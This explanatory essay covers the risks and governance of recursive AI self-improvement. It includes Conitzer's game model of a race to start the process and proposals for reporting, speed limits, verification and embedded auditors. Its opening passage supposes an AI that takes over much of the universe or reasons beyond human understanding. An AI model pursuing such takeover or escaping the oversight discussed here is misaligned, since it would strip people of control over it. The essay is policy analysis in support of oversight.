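Conitzer, a computer scientist, took part in a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member withdrew because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others suggested conditions ranging from better computer security to a deep understanding of alignment, and even a guarantee that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that they had been imagining different outcomes:

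- an AI like today's but much stronger, which stays mostly in the digital world
- an AI that runs factories and robots, but reasons in terms that people can follow
- an AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp, so that asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey

Securing computer networks would help with the first outcome but do little about the third. He knows of no good argument for expecting one outcome over the others, and concludes that nobody can yet claim that recursive self-improvement is safe. He is saying that the outcome is unknown, not that it will be disastrous, so evidence that current models behave well doesn't answer his claim.

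He then asks why anyone would start the process if it might be so harmful. In his simple model, two players each decide whether to start one. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1, and each process causes expected damage r to both players. The result depends on r and on whether a second process adds to the damage.

| Expected damage r | If two processes do twice the damage of one | If two do no more damage than one |
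|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does, depending on what each expects of the other |

The middle case in the second column is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gains by starting, whatever the other does, so an agreement to hold back needs enforcement. In the bottom case of the third column, a player who is sure that the other will hold back wants to hold back too. If the other starts anyway, the damage happens either way, so the player may as well start too and get the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would do it alone, but each expects the other to, perhaps because both got used to it when the candles were small.

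In the candle case, reliable verification could be enough, because neither side wants to cheat. Anthropic has said it expects it would pause if its competitors verifiably did so, which makes most sense in this kind of game.

The model leaves out the harm of being dominated by a rival. Suppose a player who holds back while the other starts loses an extra 1. With r at 3/2 and damages that add up, that player loses 2.5 in total but would lose only 2 by starting too, so a player who expects the other to start will also start. Fear of the other side's lead can therefore cause a race that neither side would otherwise want.

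### Reports, speed limits and auditors

Companies first use their most advanced systems internally, where the public can't see them. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify what to measure. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how companies divide their research spending, how much AI contributes to the research, how people supervise the agents, and what goes wrong. These reports would help governments tell a short burst of progress from the start of an explosion and would make a secret lead harder to keep, but they wouldn't slow development.

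The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, considers the evidence for the automation of AI research fairly good, but thinks researchers understand much less about how much it will speed up progress and what risks it poses. In an August 2026 report, it therefore favours measures that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that would study the problem.

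Limiting the pace of improvement would give people more time to respond. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace AI development deliberately. Chan and colleagues suggest allowing development to continue only under conditions such as robust monitoring, or capping how much capabilities may increase in a given period. IFP proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand is sensible, but measurements of AI's effect on progress are still too rough for a precise threshold to be easy to enforce.

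Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait are small voluntary examples. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait wildly inadequate. If only six more generations separate the start of the runaway process from extremely capable AI, as he imagines they might, the waits would total 12 weeks.

Amodei proposes a longer, legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. Six waits of 90 days would add almost a year and a half. A 90-day wait would limit the loop to about four rounds a year, however fast the research became. Companies could still make progress with their older models during the wait.

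Any limit needs a way to check that competitors, including those abroad, are keeping to it. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare verification tools and ways to pause particular research in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favourite. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill that would go further, banning self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties.

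Outside auditors working inside the companies would address the loss of oversight most directly. They could check whether a company's reports are true, watch how it supervises its agents and examine new models before it uses them for research. Chan and colleagues compare this to US nuclear power regulation, in which government inspectors work at the plants. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

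That agreement is part of a September White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. An auditor that a company can dismiss may still find a serious problem, but could not make the company stop.
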